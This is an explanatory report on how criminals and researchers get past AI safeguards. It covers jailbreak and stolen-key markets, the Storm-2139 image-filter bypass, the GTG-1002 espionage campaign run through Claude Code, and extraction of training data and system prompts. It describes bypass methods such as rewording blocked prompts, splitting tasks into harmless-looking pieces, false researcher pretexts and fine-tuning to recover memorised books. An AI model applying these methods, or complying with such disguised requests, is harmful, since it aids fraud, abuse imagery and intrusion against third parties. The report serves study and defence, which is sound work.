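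Prompt packs are the simplest product and the hardest to price. ZeroFox's June 2026 report quotes a forum user who said that cheap jailbreak prompts were on sale through Telegram channels and bots. ZeroFox also found a seller offering jailbreaks for nearly all major models, but the seller gave no prices. Developers pay for jailbreaks too. When someone on a criminal forum offered money for a Claude jailbreak in May 2025, another user replied that this would be difficult because Claude's developers had recently offered $15,000 to $20,000.

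That exchange comes from *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026), which studied 163 discussions on 21 cybercrime forums from the first seven months of 2025. Forum members liked open-weight models because these had fewer restrictions and nobody could monitor their use. But some members thought open-weight models were much weaker than the best commercial models, so they put a lot of effort into jailbreaking the commercial ones. That opinion is from 2025 and may not hold for newer open models.

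Uncensored models are easy to get. SiliconANGLE reports that the security company ThreatDown found 6,644 models on the sharing site Hugging Face whose makers had labelled them "uncensored" or something similar. People downloaded them more than 22 million times in 30 days. Many of these downloads were no doubt for legal purposes, so they don't measure a criminal market, but because they are free, they show why a buyer might not need to pay for a jailbreak.

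*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) searched three criminal forums for uncensored models. Of 16,106 listings, 32 mentioned one, and 20 of those promoted an application that used one. In the other 12, skilled users explained how to set up a model at home as an alternative to the commercial services.

### Stolen accounts and keys

A stolen account lets a criminal use a good model at someone else's expense and under someone else's name. Dupont and colleagues quote a seller who offered Google accounts with a $250-a-month AI subscription for $80 each. Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes a seller of keys for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok who was new to the underground markets but quickly attracted interest and endorsements. Sophos, a security company, hasn't confirmed the claims of the sellers it describes.

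A stolen AI account can expose the victim's data as well as cost them money. Rapid7 warns that a company's account may contain source code, legal drafts and customer data. The thief can read all of it without a prompt attack.

A stolen account doesn't remove the guardrails, however. The model will normally refuse the thief the same requests it would refuse the account's owner, so the thief also needs a jailbreak. The group known as Storm-2139 combined stolen accounts with jailbreaks.

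Other people exploit free access. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading*, found 513 open-source projects that turn free chatbots and trial offers into a connection that any software can use. Of these, 93% were created in 2026. In about a fifth of the connections they traced, the software could choose or rotate between several accounts, which lets a user with enough accounts exceed the free limit.

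Nearly all of the AI services involved forbid at least one of these practices. But breaking a provider's terms isn't necessarily a crime, and Hou and colleagues did not measure what people used the access for. Their numbers show strong demand for cheap AI, some of which presumably comes from criminals. They mention one more openly commercial case, "Poison Claude", whose operators advertised discounted access through pooled promotional credits from Amazon's cloud service.

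### Trim: from tutorial to product

A seller who calls himself Trim used a jailbreak, a resold key and conventional hacking tools together. Maor (2026) followed his posts on a Russian-language cybercrime forum and described them for Cato Networks in *How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform*. On 13 March 2026 (31 March according to Infosecurity Magazine's report on the same research), Trim posted a guide to bypassing Claude Opus's guardrails. He asked for no money, saying he wanted to earn the forum's trust, and told readers where to buy a Claude key on the grey market for $4.

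On 21 June he came back with AI Pentest Checker, a tool that searches websites for weaknesses and writes a report on them. Penetration testing is a legitimate service when the website's owner has asked for it, but Trim was offering the tool to criminals. By his account, it combined Claude Opus 4.8 and an open-weight model, GLM-5, with 14 conventional scanning programs, and could check a website in under ten minutes. He said he had adapted Claude's instructions from a leaked system prompt for Fable 5, a newer Anthropic model released 12 days earlier.

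Maor calls this a "commercially deployed" platform and a blueprint for other criminals, which is more than his evidence supports. Trim offered free access to the first 50 testers and was still looking for partners to help him make money from the tool. There is no sign of a paying customer. Maor bases his account of what the tool can do on Trim's posts, and the only outside confirmation he mentions is one forum user's reply that the jailbreaks worked.

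The case is better evidence of how little a seller needs to get started. Trim trained no model and found no flaw in Anthropic's systems. The scanning programs already existed, and he added the jailbreak and joined everything together. He published his methods three months before the product, which gave Cato, and potentially Anthropic, a chance to study them.

### Kriminal.ai: a wrapper around Grok

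ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* concludes that Kriminal.ai is a jailbreak wrapped around other companies' models, although its seller advertised it on a cybercrime network as "not a jailbreak wrapped around someone else's API". In the code that the website sends to every visitor's browser, ThreatDown found a list of suppliers that described xAI's Grok as the main engine for all conversations. Mistral and Llama models did some of the specialised work. The website also offered Claude for long documents, though the code didn't reveal how the operators got access to Claude.

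ThreatDown then asked the chatbot to drop its persona and name its model. It answered that it was Grok 4, from xAI. SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* treats the code and this answer as two independent lines of evidence. The code is stronger evidence because, as ThreatDown acknowledges, an operator can make a chatbot give any name. The two also differ slightly, since the models named in the code belong to the Grok 3 series.

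The chatbot also revealed its system prompt when asked. The prompt was a single block of text, added to every request, that told the model to disregard its limits. ThreatDown doesn't report how often the prompt worked, or how Grok would have answered without it. A forum user quoted by Dupont and colleagues claimed in April 2025 that Grok 3 would explain fraud methods without any jailbreak. If that was true of the models behind Kriminal.ai, some customers were paying for a jailbreak they didn't need.

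Paid plans cost between $12.99 and $99 a month. The website advertised more than 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages, but nobody has verified these numbers. If they are accurate, they come to about eight messages per user, while the cheapest paid plan allows about 200 a month. Most of these users must have been trying the service out or barely using it.

ThreatDown argues that the service is hard to shut down because each supplier sees only its own part; a payment company, for example, sees a payment but not what it was for. xAI sees more because it receives the jailbreak and the customer's request together. SiliconANGLE notes that xAI's rules ban jailbreaking and reselling Grok's output, and that neither company has said publicly whether it has closed the accounts involved.

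### Luciferus: selling the absence of a jailbreak

A wrapper can stop working whenever the model's developer improves its guardrails. The seller of Luciferus uses this as a selling point. Markovic (2026), in *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude*, reports that Sophos found the advert for Luciferus on the Exploit forum on 24 August. The seller claimed to have his own model, with no moral restrictions and 120 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model).

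Sophos could not confirm this. It thinks, with low confidence, that Luciferus uses Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Training a new model of that size takes a lot of money and expertise, so Luciferus more likely uses an altered version of an existing one.

If Sophos is right, customers are paying for something they could set up themselves with enough skill and hardware. Updates to ChatGPT or Claude wouldn't affect the product, but it can only do what an open model can, while a successful jailbreak gives access to a stronger model.

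Even the price was unclear, since the forum advert listed three plans at $35, $55 and $75 a month, while the service's website listed plans with different names at $22, $34.75 and $47.14. Sophos tested the cheapest by asking for a simple remote access trojan, a program that gives an attacker control of someone else's computer. Luciferus produced source code and an explanation in Russian. Sophos didn't run the code, so the test doesn't show whether the malware would have worked. The Malla study found a large gap between complying with such requests and producing working malware.

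Attackers do switch models in this way. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* describes one who, when a model refused a task, switched to an uncensored version that did it. The company saw no sophisticated tricks in the cases it studied. That is bad news for developers, but it suggests that many criminals have little reason to pay for a clever jailbreak.

### Is there a mature market?

The market was still immature in 2023, when Lin and colleagues did their buying. Buyers could not count on receiving a product after they paid, or on getting a better one for a higher price. By 2026 sellers had adopted the practices of ordinary software companies, such as monthly plans and customer support. But Rapid7 still found the market volatile and full of fraud, with many short-lived products under new names. It describes some of the smaller brands as "scam-of-the-month" services. Memberships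 start at a few dozen dollars, and the most elaborate systems can cost thousands, but Rapid7 says these prices are only a rough guide because they change so fast.

Much of the evidence for 2026 comes from companies that sell security products, including Cato, Cisco Talos, Rapid7, Sophos, ThreatDown and ZeroFox. They have the best access to criminal forums, but also a commercial interest in making the threat look serious. Dupont and colleagues give an example of exaggeration from outside the industry. A report from MIT's business school claimed that 80% of ransomware used AI, and experienced security professionals quickly debunked it. Rapid7's scepticism is more convincing because it goes against the company's interest.

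Two academic studies also point to a small market. Dupont and colleagues found 27 criminal AI products in the forum discussions, but only six came up more than twice. WormGPT came up most often, with 13 mentions, about two years after the original had closed. Forum members were wary of the products. One suspected that GhostGPT was only a jailbroken ChatGPT on Telegram, and another dismissed DarkGPT as marketing aimed at beginners. The most common topic in the discussions was how to misuse ordinary AI products.

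This study also has limits. The data came from Flare, a security company that employs one of the three researchers, and Flare's AI tools made the first selection. Undercover analysts may have written some of the posts. Like the public jailbreak collections, forum data also excludes anything people keep private.

Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, used a much larger collection of more than 100 million posts from over 15 years. They found plenty of interest in AI but little disruption to how cybercrime works, except in areas that were already highly automated, such as social media bots. Most criminals who used AI chose mainstream products over ones made for crime. AI mainly helped people who could already program, while beginners got more from ready-made scripts.

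Hughes and colleagues also think jailbroken models matter less for teaching hacking than people fear, because newcomers join these communities for company as well as knowledge. They found signs that guardrails were working. This seems to contradict Cisco Talos, which saw guardrails accomplish little. The two may describe different people, because Talos covers attackers who were already active, while a forum also includes those who tried and gave up. Hughes and colleagues published in March 2026, before Trim's product and the other two services became known, so their findings may not hold for the newest models.

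There is some evidence of growth. Since January 2026, Sophos has seen more forum posts offering to hire or work with people who can put AI to criminal use, including prompt engineers. This suggests that the skill is in demand and that some criminals would rather employ someone than rely on a finished chatbot. The larger numbers, such as the Hugging Face downloads and the projects that Hou and colleagues counted, mostly measure free access to AI.

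By 16 June 2026, a week after the release of Fable 5, ZeroFox had found no jailbreaks of it or its sister model, Mythos 5, on offer on Telegram. This gives some indication of how quickly the market responds to a new model, but a week is a short time, and a US government order had restricted access to both models on 12 June, which limited what sellers could offer.

One forum user claimed to have bypassed Fable 5's restrictions on computer security topics within a day of its release. He posted the whole jailbreak file, with a demonstration and an explanation, instead of selling it, so Anthropic could have found it as easily as any criminal could. ZeroFox doesn't say whether the jailbreak worked.

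## Guardrail bypass in two real campaigns: Storm-2139 and GTG-1002

Most jailbreaks on sale have no known victims, but in two better-documented cases, people got past a model's guardrails as part of an operation that harmed others. Storm-2139 is Microsoft's name for a network that sold access to AI image generators, which customers used to make sexual images of celebrities. GTG-1002 is Anthropic's name for a hacking group that it accuses of spying for the Chinese state.

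Each account comes mainly from the company whose product the attackers misused. The bypass was only one part of each operation, so it helps to ask what the attackers could have done without it.

### Who ran Storm-2139

In July 2024, Phillip Misner, who heads Microsoft's AI incident team, learned that someone was using a customer's stolen API key to make sexualised images of celebrities. According to Microsoft, his team cancelled the key, but more stolen keys soon appeared on an anonymous message board. The keys gave access to the Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft rents out OpenAI's models, including the image generator DALL-E.

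Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia on 19 December 2024, according to Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024). Two months later it had identified several of them, and it named four in Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025). The complaint is the most detailed account of the network, but it presents only Microsoft's allegations.

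The network had three kinds of member, according to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI*. Creators wrote the tools, providers adapted them and supplied them to customers, often at several price levels, and users made the images. The complaint describes six creators and providers, who appear to live in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong, Vietnam, Austria and the US state of Illinois.

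It also lists seven users, four of whom allegedly made intimate or misogynist images of celebrities. The other three, in Argentina, Paraguay and Denmark, got into Microsoft's systems but don't appear to have made anything that broke its rules.

The network also targeted companies other than Microsoft. The defendant in Hong Kong had a version of the software for Google's cloud, along with what looked like stolen Google keys, and two other defendants had versions that worked with several companies' AI services.

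Nobody has published a reliable count of the customers. The sender of an anonymous email to Microsoft's lawyers claimed that one of the network's servers had more than 3,500 users. Microsoft suspects that several people who sent such tips were members trying to blame each other, so the number may be exaggerated.

### How the stolen keys and the bypass worked together

The stolen keys got users into Azure but left its guardrails in place, so the network combined them with other tools and tricks.

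| Part | What it did | What it helped get past |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen API key | Identified the request as a real customer's | Login and payment |
| Relay server | Passed requests to Azure and images back to the user | Controls on where a customer's images can go |
| Image program | Gave users a simple form, tried to stop Azure rewriting their prompts and reported refusals | Prompt rewriting |
| Users' own wording | Hid what the request was for | Content filters |

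Microsoft told the court that it didn't know exactly how the network had obtained all the keys, but said publicly that customers had left them exposed online, where members of the network collected them. The two accounts are compatible, since programmers often accidentally publish code containing a key.

A user typed a description into the image program, which sent it to the relay server. The server forwarded it to Azure with the stolen key, in a form that imitated a legitimate request. If DALL-E produced an image, the server saved a copy and returned the image to the user. If a filter blocked the request, the server recorded the block.

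Azure had several guardrails at this point. Classifiers checked both the prompt and the result for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and rated each at one of four severity levels. Azure also rewrote every DALL-E prompt by default, partly to control how the model depicted public figures.

The image program was designed to prevent this rewriting and tell the user when Azure had rejected a prompt. Microsoft argues that this feedback, combined with direct access to the service, let the network work out how to get around the filters. Users did much of this themselves by rewording blocked prompts and telling each other what had succeeded. Some referred to celebrities or forbidden subjects in ways the filters didn't recognise.

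These wordings were undocumented attacks as long as only the users knew them. But every attempt went through Microsoft's servers, which normally keep prompts and results for up to 30 days, so analysts could study what the users had typed. Microsoft reports that it has since dealt with the methods the analysts found.

The stolen keys probably made the users less careful. When Azure's monitoring confirms repeated abuse, Microsoft normally emails the customer and may suspend the account. Here the customer was the victim of the theft, so the users would not have received the warning, and if one key stopped working they could switch to another.

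### What the users made

The network produced thousands of abusive images of celebrities, women and people of colour. Many were sexually explicit, and others were violent or hateful. Microsoft has not named the celebrities, and it kept the images and prompts out of its court filings to avoid spreading them further. It says it has notified the victims it knows about.

Azure attaches a hidden label, called Content Credentials, to each image to record that AI made it. The network's software could replace the label with its own. The original labels still helped investigators trace many of the images, so users evidently didn't always remove them.

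### What the court ordered and what happened next

The court issued a temporary restraining order and then a preliminary injunction, which let Microsoft seize a website that the network depended on. Masada, a lawyer in the company's Digital Crimes Unit, announced the seizure on 10 January 2025 in *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content*. Members of the network reacted by guessing at each other's identities and posting personal details of Microsoft's lawyers. Some of the tips that followed helped Microsoft identify defendants.

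Most of the claims in the lawsuit do not depend on the guardrail bypass. The claims of computer fraud, racketeering, trespass and interference with contracts are mainly about people using Microsoft customers' keys and spending those customers' money. A trademark claim concerns the labels, which named Microsoft as the source of the images.

The bypass matters most in the claims under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law against breaking the technical locks on copyrighted works. Microsoft argues that its filtering software is a creative work and that the defendants unlawfully got around the measures protecting it. As an alternative to its actual losses, it asks for $200 to $2,500 for each of at least 2,500 acts, a total of between $500,000 and $6.25 million. Even these claims rely partly on the stolen keys. Someone who jailbroke DALL-E from their own paid account would break Microsoft's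 terms, but Microsoft would have much less to sue over.

Microsoft dropped its claims against the person in Illinois, though it can bring them again. It said it wanted to avoid complications if prosecutors opened a criminal case. It has also withheld the name of someone in Florida. In February 2025 it was preparing referrals to law enforcement in the US and abroad, and by May it was making them.

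There is no sign yet that anyone has been punished. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a timeline of its cases up to June 2026, mentions the seizure of the network's domains but no arrest or judgment, though it reports such outcomes for other groups, such as arrests in Nigeria and prison sentences in Egypt. The timeline may omit an arrest, and the four named defendants all appear to live outside the United States.

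According to the timeline, the seizure cut off the network's income. In court, however, Microsoft said it had ended the use of the stolen keys in September 2024, three months before it sued, by cancelling and replacing them. It expected the defendants to start again if they got new keys.

### What the bypass added for Storm-2139

The three users who broke no content rules needed only a stolen key, which let them use a good image generator at somebody else's expense. Users who wanted sexual images of real people also needed the bypass, because Azure's filters were meant to block such images. Microsoft doesn't report what share of the prompts got through, so it's unclear whether the filters were easy to bypass or the users were persistent.

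The bypass offered less of an advantage over open-weight models. Since 2022, anyone with a suitable graphics card has been able to run an open image model such as Stable Diffusion at home, with no company checking the prompts, and people were already using such models to make sexual images. The bypass therefore didn't make a new kind of abuse possible. It probably added convenience, since users needed neither the hardware nor the skill to set up a model, and perhaps better images. Microsoft hasn't published a comparison that would confirm either advantage.

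### GTG-1002: a spying campaign run through Claude

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code, its tool for writing and running software with Claude. The company investigated for ten days and banned the accounts involved as it found them. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published that November, Anthropic attributed the activity with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

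GTG-1002 targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group broke into a small number of them. The operators disguised their purpose by posing as security professionals doing legitimate testing and by giving Claude the work in small pieces that looked harmless on their own.

According to Anthropic, Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, including scanning networks, looking for weaknesses, trying stolen passwords and sorting through the data it collected. People chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as going from scanning to breaking in. Anthropic estimated that they made about four to six of these decisions per campaign.

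The figure is an estimate, and Anthropic didn't explain how it counted. It also measures the amount of work rather than its importance, so a person who does a tenth of the work may still determine whether the operation succeeds by picking the target and deciding when to attack.

Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as secret. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic described as an obstacle to fully automatic attacks.

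### The missing evidence

Security researchers quickly objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, which companies normally include when they report on a hacking group. These are traces of an attack, such as internet addresses the intruders used or fingerprints of their files, that other organisations can look for in their own networks. Kevin Beaumont, an independent researcher, found the omission suspicious and thought existing security products would probably detect the open-source tools involved.

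Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, told Ars Technica he didn't believe attackers could get so much cooperation from models that often refuse or frustrate everyone else.

Anthropic's announcement originally said that Claude made thousands of requests per second, which Anthropic later corrected to thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic also said it had notified the affected organisations and worked with the authorities. They may have seen evidence that isn't public, but that doesn't help other companies find out whether the same group has been in their networks.

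The objections are good reasons to doubt the 80 to 90% figure and the attribution to China, neither of which outsiders can check, but weaker reasons to doubt that the misuse happened. Anthropic could see what the operators asked Claude to do, and although it benefits from a story that shows how capable Claude is, it also admitted that Claude's guardrails failed. Tentler's comparison with ordinary users is not conclusive, because a team that builds its own software around a model and can retry failed steps may get much more out of it than someone typing into a chat window.

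### What the bypass added for GTG-1002

The group mostly used ordinary open-source security-testing tools, connected by software that let Claude operate them. Its hacking methods were not new, and a state-backed group could presumably have paid people to run the same tools. Deceiving Claude saved the group labour, because a few operators could work on many targets at once. Anthropic didn't compare the campaign with a human team of known size, so the saving could be large or modest.

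With an open-weight model, the operators wouldn't have needed the deception, and no company could have banned them from using it. They chose Claude and accepted the risk that Anthropic would notice, which it did. This suggests that they considered Claude better for the job. Some forum members in the study by Dupont and colleagues jailbroke commercial models for the same reason. But the operators' choice doesn't prove that Claude was better, and open-weight models have improved since 2025.

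It is also hard to train a model to refuse requests that use this disguise. Companies hire security professionals to attack their systems, and those professionals need a model to do much of what GTG-1002 asked for. A model that receives one small task at a time can't determine whether the network's owner has agreed to it. Anthropic caught the group by looking at patterns of activity across accounts, which showed the scale of the operation.

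### Thinner evidence from violent groups

No case involving a violent group is documented nearly as well. The most specific claim, from the Gleave interview, is that Boko Haram's cells taught each other jailbreaking and used language models to develop explosives.

If that's right, members had met enough refusals to think jailbreaking was worth teaching. This is better evidence of demand than a Telegram advert, where the seller may be inventing both the product and the customers. But Boko Haram had already been making bombs for about a decade when ChatGPT came out, and a passing mention in an interview doesn't establish which models the group used, whether the answers were correct, or whether anyone built a device they couldn't have built before.

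By mid-2026 terrorism researchers had logged more than 30 plots and attacks in which someone used AI for practical help. That total includes AI use with or without a jailbreak, and most of these people may not have needed one. In a pilot test that year, researchers sent terrorism-related requests to 27 models, most of them open-weight. They used no jailbreak and tried each request only once. About a third of the answers gave real help beyond what an ordinary web search would provide.

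The models' answers depended heavily on the stated reason for the request. The models complied 17% of the time when the researchers stated a harmful purpose and 42% of the time when they presented the same request as research. The researchers didn't count this as a jailbreak, but lying about being a researcher takes no special skill and is much the same as what GTG-1002 did.

A proper jailbreak probably matters more for explosives, where the models refused about 80% of requests. They were much more willing to help with other things a violent group needs, such as avoiding detection. Jailbreaking might therefore give a group like Boko Haram access to bomb-making advice but little other help it couldn't already get from the models.

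The test included two open-weight models whose guardrails somebody had deliberately removed, and these complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. Even for explosives, a group that can run such a model, or find someone to host it, needs no jailbreak and leaves no record with a developer. It may get worse advice than from the best commercial model, and a confident wrong answer about explosives can kill the person who follows it. The two percentages measure compliance, not accuracy, so they don't show how much accuracy a group would lose by switching.

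## Getting a model to reveal what it holds: training data and system prompts

The users of Storm-2139 and the operators of GTG-1002 wanted a model to make or do something for them. Other attackers want information that the model already holds. This is either training text that the model can reproduce from its weights or text in the model's input, which normally includes the operator's system prompt.

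### What it means to memorise text

Training adjusts a model's weights to predict the next token well, and as a side effect the model can recite some passages word for word, especially ones that occur many times in the training data. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two ways to test for this. In the first, a tester gives the model the beginning of a training passage. If the model supplies the rest, the passage is "discoverably" memorised. In the second, an attacker who has never seen the training data tries to find a prompt that makes the model output a passage from it. Passages obtained this way are "extractably" memorised.

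Many models could complete about 1% of their training data when given the start of each passage, but the best-known attack on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, had verifiably recovered only about 0.00001%. Nasr and colleagues suspected that the attack had recovered more than this, and that nobody had been able to check most of its output.

To find out, they ran the old attack on nine models with public training data. They generated a billion tokens from each model and searched the training data for copies. They counted only exact matches of at least 50 tokens in a row, or roughly 38 words. They chose this length after comparing recent news articles with older training data. Apart from quotations, the two never shared more than 25 tokens in a row, so they doubled that number to be safe. Each model produced between several hundred thousand and several million different sequences from its training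 data, and larger models generally produced more.

### Why ChatGPT seemed safe

GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT, seemed to have memorised almost nothing when tested with the old attack. Only 0.02% of the 50 million tokens it generated belonged to a copied passage, compared with 0.85% for a closely related OpenAI model without the conversational training.

Chat training makes it harder for an attacker to extract training data. A chat model replies to a message instead of continuing it, so an attacker can't get the rest of a document just by typing its start. The model may also have learned to decline requests to recite text.

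The researchers then found that a pointless task, unrelated to training data, could break ChatGPT's conversational habits. ChatGPT began the task normally but eventually drifted into text that read like random web pages. Much of this was nonsense, but some was copied exactly from its training data. The model produced training data about 150 times as often as it did when behaving properly. The researchers' own post, *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, reports that over 5% of the output was copied when they used the most effective version of the request.

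Nasr and colleagues don't know for certain why their request worked. Developers join many documents together for training and put a marker between them, so a model learns to ignore what came before the marker and start afresh. The researchers suspect that their request had a similar effect. They found signs of this inside LLaMA 7B, a smaller model from Meta, but that model did not go on to produce training data.

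A developer running the usual test would probably have missed the memorised text. When the researchers gave ChatGPT the beginnings of the 1,000 longest passages they had extracted from it, it completed only 3.5% correctly, although it had produced all of them under the attack. The related model without conversational training completed 75%. Chat training had therefore made the memorised text harder to reach without removing it.

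### Checking the passages and counting them

OpenAI has not published its training data, so Nasr and colleagues built a substitute by combining four large public collections of training text, mostly web pages, into a nine-terabyte corpus. They then built a suffix array, an index of every position in the corpus sorted by the text that follows it, which lets software look up a passage the way a reader looks up a word in a dictionary. Building the index and running all the searches took three weeks on one very large computer.

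A match of 50 tokens is very unlikely to be a coincidence, but the corpus missed many real copies. When the researchers manually searched Google for 494 outputs, they found 150 on the web, while the corpus contained only 70.

The researchers recovered more than 10,000 different passages for $200 in fees. The longest, a website's terms of service, was over 4,000 characters long. Others came from novels, poems, research papers and computer code, and one was a working bitcoin address.

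Some of the passages contained personal data, such as an email signature with someone's contact details. The researchers checked 15,000 outputs for names, addresses, phone numbers and similar details, and confirmed memorised personal information in 16.9% of them, or about 2,500. Yet the paper mentions only "dozens of individuals", perhaps because many of the details belonged to businesses or to the same few people.

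The privacy harm has limits. Nasr and colleagues could confirm only text that was also in public collections, so the details they verified had already been online. They also could not choose whose details the model revealed. But people may have since deleted the original pages, and the researchers warn that a better attack might be able to target a particular person.

They also estimated how much ChatGPT had memorised in total, using a method that biologists use to estimate how many species they have yet to see. In its simplest form, the Good–Turing estimate is:

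chance that the next passage is new ≈ n₁ / n

Here n is the number of passages recovered so far, counting repeats, and n₁ is the number that appeared exactly once. More than 93% of the memorised passages recovered from ChatGPT had appeared only once, so the next one recovered would very probably have been new. This suggests that ChatGPT had memorised far more passages than were recovered.

The method gave a minimum of 1.5 million different 50-token sequences, which the researchers call a poor estimate because they had so little data. If ChatGPT followed the same pattern as GPT-Neo 6B, an open model they had sampled much more heavily, the total would be hundreds of millions of sequences, or about a gigabyte of text. The larger figure is a rough guess because it depends entirely on the comparison with GPT-Neo.

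### What OpenAI fixed

The researchers discovered the attack on 11 July 2023, reported it to OpenAI on 30 August and gave the company 90 days before publishing in November. Several other people independently found the same trick in early August, and at least one posted about it, but they didn't realise that the strange output was training data.

The paper thanks OpenAI for helping to mitigate the problem, but CPO Magazine noted that the company had made no public statement. According to Security Affairs' *Researchers devised an attack technique to extract ChatGPT training data*, OpenAI either trained the model to refuse such requests or filtered them out. The paper doesn't confirm either explanation.

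Both measures would stop this exploit without fixing the underlying vulnerability, which is that the model has memorised the text. The attack did not work on any other commercial model the researchers tried, so OpenAI was the obvious company to tell. But other models memorise text too, and a different attack may extract it.

### Extraction from newer models

*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes two later attacks that undo a chat model's alignment training and recover thousands of training passages from ChatGPT.

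The clearest results on newer commercial models concern books. Between mid-August and mid-September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried to extract 13 well-known books from four models (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). They gave each model a book's opening words and asked it to continue the text exactly. If the answer was close enough to the original, they used software to keep requesting more text until the model refused, it reached the end of the book, or they reached a set limit on requests.

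They scored the result as the fraction of the book's words that were recovered. Words counted only if they were in the right order and belonged to a nearly exact passage with at least 100 matching words. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the first request. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers used a known jailbreak that automatically sends many random variations of a request until one works. The table shows the results for the first Harry Potter book.

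| Model | Variations needed | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | None | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

The table can't be used to rank the models by risk, because the researchers used different settings for each one and reported their best runs. GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter, so it may have memorised much more than it produced. Most of the other attempts recovered 10% of a book or less, although Claude reproduced nearly all of three more books, including George Orwell's *1984*. As a check, the researchers tried a novel published in July 2025, after all four models had finished training. The first step failed on every model, as expected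 if the method depends on memorised text.

Ahmed and colleagues reported their findings to the four companies on 9 September 2025 and waited 90 days, until 9 December. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the report, and the paper mentions no reply from xAI. By late November Anthropic had removed Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its chat interface, though the researchers don't say it did so because of their report. At the end of the 90 days, the procedure still worked on some of the systems.

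Someone who can fine-tune a model may not need a jailbreak. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full prose, then gave them summaries of other books and compared the output with the originals. Models fine-tuned only on Haruki Murakami's novels reproduced text by more than 30 other authors. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, worked about as well in a test on one book, while fine-tuning on machine-written stories recovered very little. Fine-tuning on text the model has already memorised probably restores its access to the rest of what it memorised.

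The headline result, up to 85–90% of a book, needs careful reading because it counts matches as short as five words. When the researchers trained a model on one author's books and tested it on another's, matches of five to nine words made up about three quarters of the recovered text. But the fine-tuned GPT-4o also reproduced 68.9% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* in passages of at least 50 words. Before fine-tuning, it had never copied more than 26 words in a row from any of the 81 books.

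Older attacks work poorly on some newer models. *Retracing the Past* (2025) tested several on chat versions of Llama 3, and they recovered exact 50-token passages at most about 1.4% of the time. The paper's own method, which confuses the model and requires fine-tuning it, recovered them 2.8% to 6.0% of the time. When a few wrong tokens were allowed, its rate on the larger of the two models rose to 17.2–18.8%.

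These results are weak evidence about how easily personal data can be extracted. Famous books are the easiest case because they are copied and quoted all over the web, and Nasr and colleagues found that models reproduce repeated text more readily. The attacker also needs the opening of the book or a summary of it. A private person's phone number may appear only once or twice in the training data, and an attacker who doesn't already know it can't easily tell it from numbers the model invents.

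### System prompts from 1,200 applications

A system prompt is easier to extract than training data because its whole text is in the model's context in every conversation. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) counts even a paraphrase of the prompt as a leak. It also warns that success at one kind of attack, such as a jailbreak, doesn't establish success at another.

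In *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested how often working products leak their prompts. They chose 200 applications on each of six platforms: OpenAI's GPT Store, Quora's Poe, ByteDance's Coze and the agent-building sites of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. They collected published attack prompts and sent each one to every application ten times. Of the 1,200 applications, 1,064 (89%) leaked their prompts. The rate ranged from 81% to 93.5% across the platforms, but the paper doesn't identify which platform had which rate.

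The researchers couldn't see the real prompts, so they had to judge whether an answer was a leak or an invention. They asked the developer when they could. Otherwise, the same content had to appear in at least seven of the ten answers, and two researchers then had to agree that it was a leak. A model seems unlikely to invent the same prompt seven times if the text is long and detailed.

About 52% of the leaking applications had instructions telling the model to keep the prompt secret. The paper doesn't report how many of the 136 applications that didn't leak also had them, so the figure doesn't show that such instructions are useless.

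Every leaked prompt revealed how the application worked. Other contents were rarer:

| What the prompt revealed | Share of leaking applications |
|---|---|
| Details of tools and workflows | 5.1% |
| Private documents from the application's knowledge base | 4.7% |
| The developer's personal details, such as a home address | 2.9% |
| API keys and other access secrets | 1.6% |
| Internal rules for resisting jailbreaks and injections | 0.8% |

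The 1.6% is about 17 applications. One was a popular travel planner whose developer had put the key for a mapping service in the prompt, so anyone who extracted the prompt could use the service at the developer's expense.

All six platforms acknowledged the report. Alibaba and Baidu rated the leaks as medium-severity vulnerabilities and paid bounties, while the others gave no rating.

Extraction was also easy in other tests. *Red-Teaming Coding Agents from a Tool-Invocation Perspective* (2025) recovered most of the prompts of six coding agents, and *Just Ask* (2026) claims success on all 41 commercial models it tried. *Just Ask* also had to judge success by the consistency of the answers, because the real prompts were secret.

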